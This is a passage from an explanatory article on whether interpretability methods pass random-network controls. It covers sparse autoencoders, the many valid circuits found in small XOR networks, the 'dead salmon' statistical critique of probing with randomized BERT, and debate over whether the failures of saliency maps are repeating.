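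Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens in its top examples. They used entropy, as Hedström and colleagues had done for the pixel scores of saliency maps. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. The average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas, but tended to stay low in the randomized models.

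The control had the highest entropy, but its features were nearly impossible to describe, so high entropy alone isn't a good sign. Heap and colleagues found the clearest difference when they looked at both measures together. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted a description.

| Measure | Does it separate trained from randomized models? |
|---|---|
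| Auto-interpretability score | Partly in small models, barely in large ones |
| Reconstruction accuracy | Often not |
| Effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions | Not meaningful, because a random model predicts badly anyway |
| Spread over tokens | Yes, especially in later layers |
| Spread and interpretability score together | Yes |

In the 2018 test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the method fixed, randomized the network and found that some maps hardly changed. Heap and colleagues instead trained a new autoencoder for each network and compared the autoencoders' scores, not their features. Two autoencoders can get the same score with entirely different features. The result is strong evidence against using the average score as proof that an autoencoder has found learned computation, but, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that a trained model's features would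 be there without training.

### Why random weights leave structure behind

A random network still receives ordinary language, which is full of structure. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of underlying features, x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few coefficients in z describe the result. An autoencoder can therefore find sparse features after a random layer because the layer's input already had them. Nonlinear layers don't necessarily destroy this structure. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they didn't determine whether preserved or increased sparsity explains the results for language models.

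On this view, the autoencoder's "Stark" feature is accurate, because the random network represents that token consistently. It would be wrong, however, to claim that the network learned to represent the word. Some saliency maps could have been defended in the same way, since a random convolutional network does respond to edges.

Earlier results had also been more favourable to autoencoders. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and co-authors' interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers in 2023. Karvonen and co-authors found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare in the input the way an unusual word is. If so, random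 networks are a particularly demanding control for language, where the tokens themselves carry a lot of meaning.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They froze the encoder at random values in one baseline and the decoder in another. In a third, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. They trained the main set of autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google.

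Their headline comparison is between ordinary autoencoders and the baselines:

| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising because it involves an intervention. To edit a fact, the researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo", swap the features selected by a trained mask, and check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but keeps French as its language. With tens of thousands of directions available, a good mask can apparently select a useful combination even if the individual directions are poor. A successful edit shows that the combination affects the model, but not that each feature in it stands for one concept.

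The baseline that did best was only partly random, however. Its constraint left much room for learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an orthogonal direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The baseline's encoder was also fully trainable. Korznikov and colleagues chose the constraint because they had noticed that directions stay near their starting points in ordinary training too.

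The stricter baselines did clearly worse on some measures. Their reconstruction scores were 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.85 for full training, and their editing scores were 0.57 to 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. In classification, however, a frozen decoder matched full training at 0.70 in one setting, perhaps because some features out of tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

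Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, but the TopK result shows that the approach can work under favourable conditions. Like Heap and colleagues, they present their findings as a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are currently evaluated, not as a final judgment on the method.

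### Thousands of circuits for one function

Circuits have a different problem, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied in networks small enough to search systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as

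(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

A mechanistic explanation should identify which combination of logic gates the network uses to compute XOR, and where. Méloux and colleagues first searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85 such circuits. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

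They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they set a step of the algorithm to the value it would have for another input, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 minimal matches with perfect agreement, including some for each algorithm.

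Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit may produce another working circuit, and Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two formulas for XOR are different accounts of the computation, and because both scored perfectly, the scores gave no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not occur in language models, though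 they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the position paper on statistical standards, includes a simpler example that also points to a remedy. Let two neurons A and B both copy the input X, and let the output be 1 if either is 1. To test a circuit, researchers keep its neurons and set the others to zero:

| Circuit | Reproduces the normal output? | Predicts the output if someone sets A to 1? | Predicts the output if someone sets B to 1? |
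|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three circuits pass the usual test. Preferring the smallest doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Only the extra interventions identify the complete circuit. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed a demanding causal test.

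### The dead salmon and the random BERT

The position paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the photographs because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Among 1,000 unrelated quantities tested at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant.

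*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar demonstration with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over the words of a sentence and looked for components that correlated with whether the review was positive. Many correlations were significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the activations also did better than guessing. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expected that doing so would remove the weak correlations.

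The probe is the harder case, because its success need not be a statistical accident. To deal with it, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network. If B is the number of copies,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the real network and about 0.05 if four do.

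The researchers applied this to three probes:

- For film-review sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks. The difference did grow in later layers.
- For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized networks.
- For the location of places, they used a small Pythia model and kept its trained embeddings in the randomized copies. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the trained model's final layers were clearly better than the random ones.

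BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. An average over words is a crude summary of a sentence, and the test could have missed a real difference. The location result is more informative because it separates what the embeddings already contain from what later layers add.

The salmon comparison also understates the information in a random network. A dead fish has no information about the photographs, but a random BERT receives the words of the review and keeps much of the information in them, so "wonderful" and "awful" still produce different activations. The paper acknowledges this for parts of speech and says its result doesn't mean that the other layers lack the information. The probe correctly detects the information, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network computed it.

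Even so, the paper calls correcting dead-salmon results "a low bar". Comparison with a randomly weighted network tests only one alternative to the proposed explanation. Comparison with a partly trained network, or one with a single randomized block, would rule out others. An explanation that beats the random networks also isn't necessarily unique, as circuits A and B show, and a probe that easily passes may still detect information that the model never uses. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state the exact question an explanation is meant to answer, report their uncertainty, and present all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one.

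### Interventions and practical use

Defenders of mechanistic work reasonably reply to the random-network results that its best evidence comes from interventions. If suppressing a feature in a trained language model changes its answer to a question about Paris and leaves other answers alone, input structure that survives random weights can't explain the effect, because a random model can't answer the question.

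Interventions have problems too, as the silent neuron h₂ and the editing scores of the partly random autoencoders show. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. The brief silencing had disturbed regions downstream. Language models can similarly compensate when researchers remove an attention head. Hu and colleagues conclude that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. They recommend predicting, before an intervention, where an effect should appear and what should stay the same.

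Sparse autoencoders have also been tested on practical tasks, and the best-known negative results came from people who had built them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and other members of the team reported that classifiers based on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite the report alongside other poor results on practical tasks.

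In December 2025 the team described a wider move towards "pragmatic" interpretability. It had shifted from trying to reverse engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems, trying simple methods first and judging its work by measurable progress.

The comparison with linear probes undermines the claim that autoencoders are the best tool for such tasks, but it is weaker evidence about whether their features are real. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect, while an autoencoder learns its features without labels for the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports the pragmatic approach of judging methods by their usefulness, but points out that a practical benchmark without a random control can still give false positives.

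### Is the saliency episode repeating?

The argument that newer methods are repeating the failure of saliency maps rests on how similar the failures look. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits together as methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It argues that they share a deeper fault, which is that the available evidence usually fits more than one explanation. If that is right, studying internal features instead of pixels won't solve the problem, and neither will better methods of the same kind. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that the field's more recent work will succeed.

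Others treat the resemblance as a reason to raise standards. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list failing to test a method on random models or scrambled labels as a common pitfall in the field, citing the 2018 paper. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found both partly correct, but the first two had used methods too different to compare directly. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, which would gradually lead to shared guidelines for auditors. They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong.

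Defenders of mechanistic methods can point out that the controls arrived much sooner than they did for saliency maps. Gradient maps appeared in 2013, and the randomization tests followed five years later. Bricken and co-authors compared trained and random models in the same 2023 work that helped make sparse autoencoders popular, although they tested only a one-layer model, and the reassuring result didn't hold for larger ones. The newer failures also mostly concern scores, whereas with guided backpropagation the explanation itself barely changed when researchers randomized the upper layers. Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate trained models from random ones.

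Some mechanistic findings have also held up under changes that should have exposed an illusion. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carried it out. They also cite a 2026 study of independently trained autoencoders, in which individual features varied but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Hu and colleagues use saliency maps as a warning that what researchers see depends on how they measure it, but they still regard mechanistic interpretability as a science that can make discoveries. In their view, when a feature is unstable, researchers may have chosen the wrong unit to study, and the stable structure may lie in a group of features or in the algorithm.
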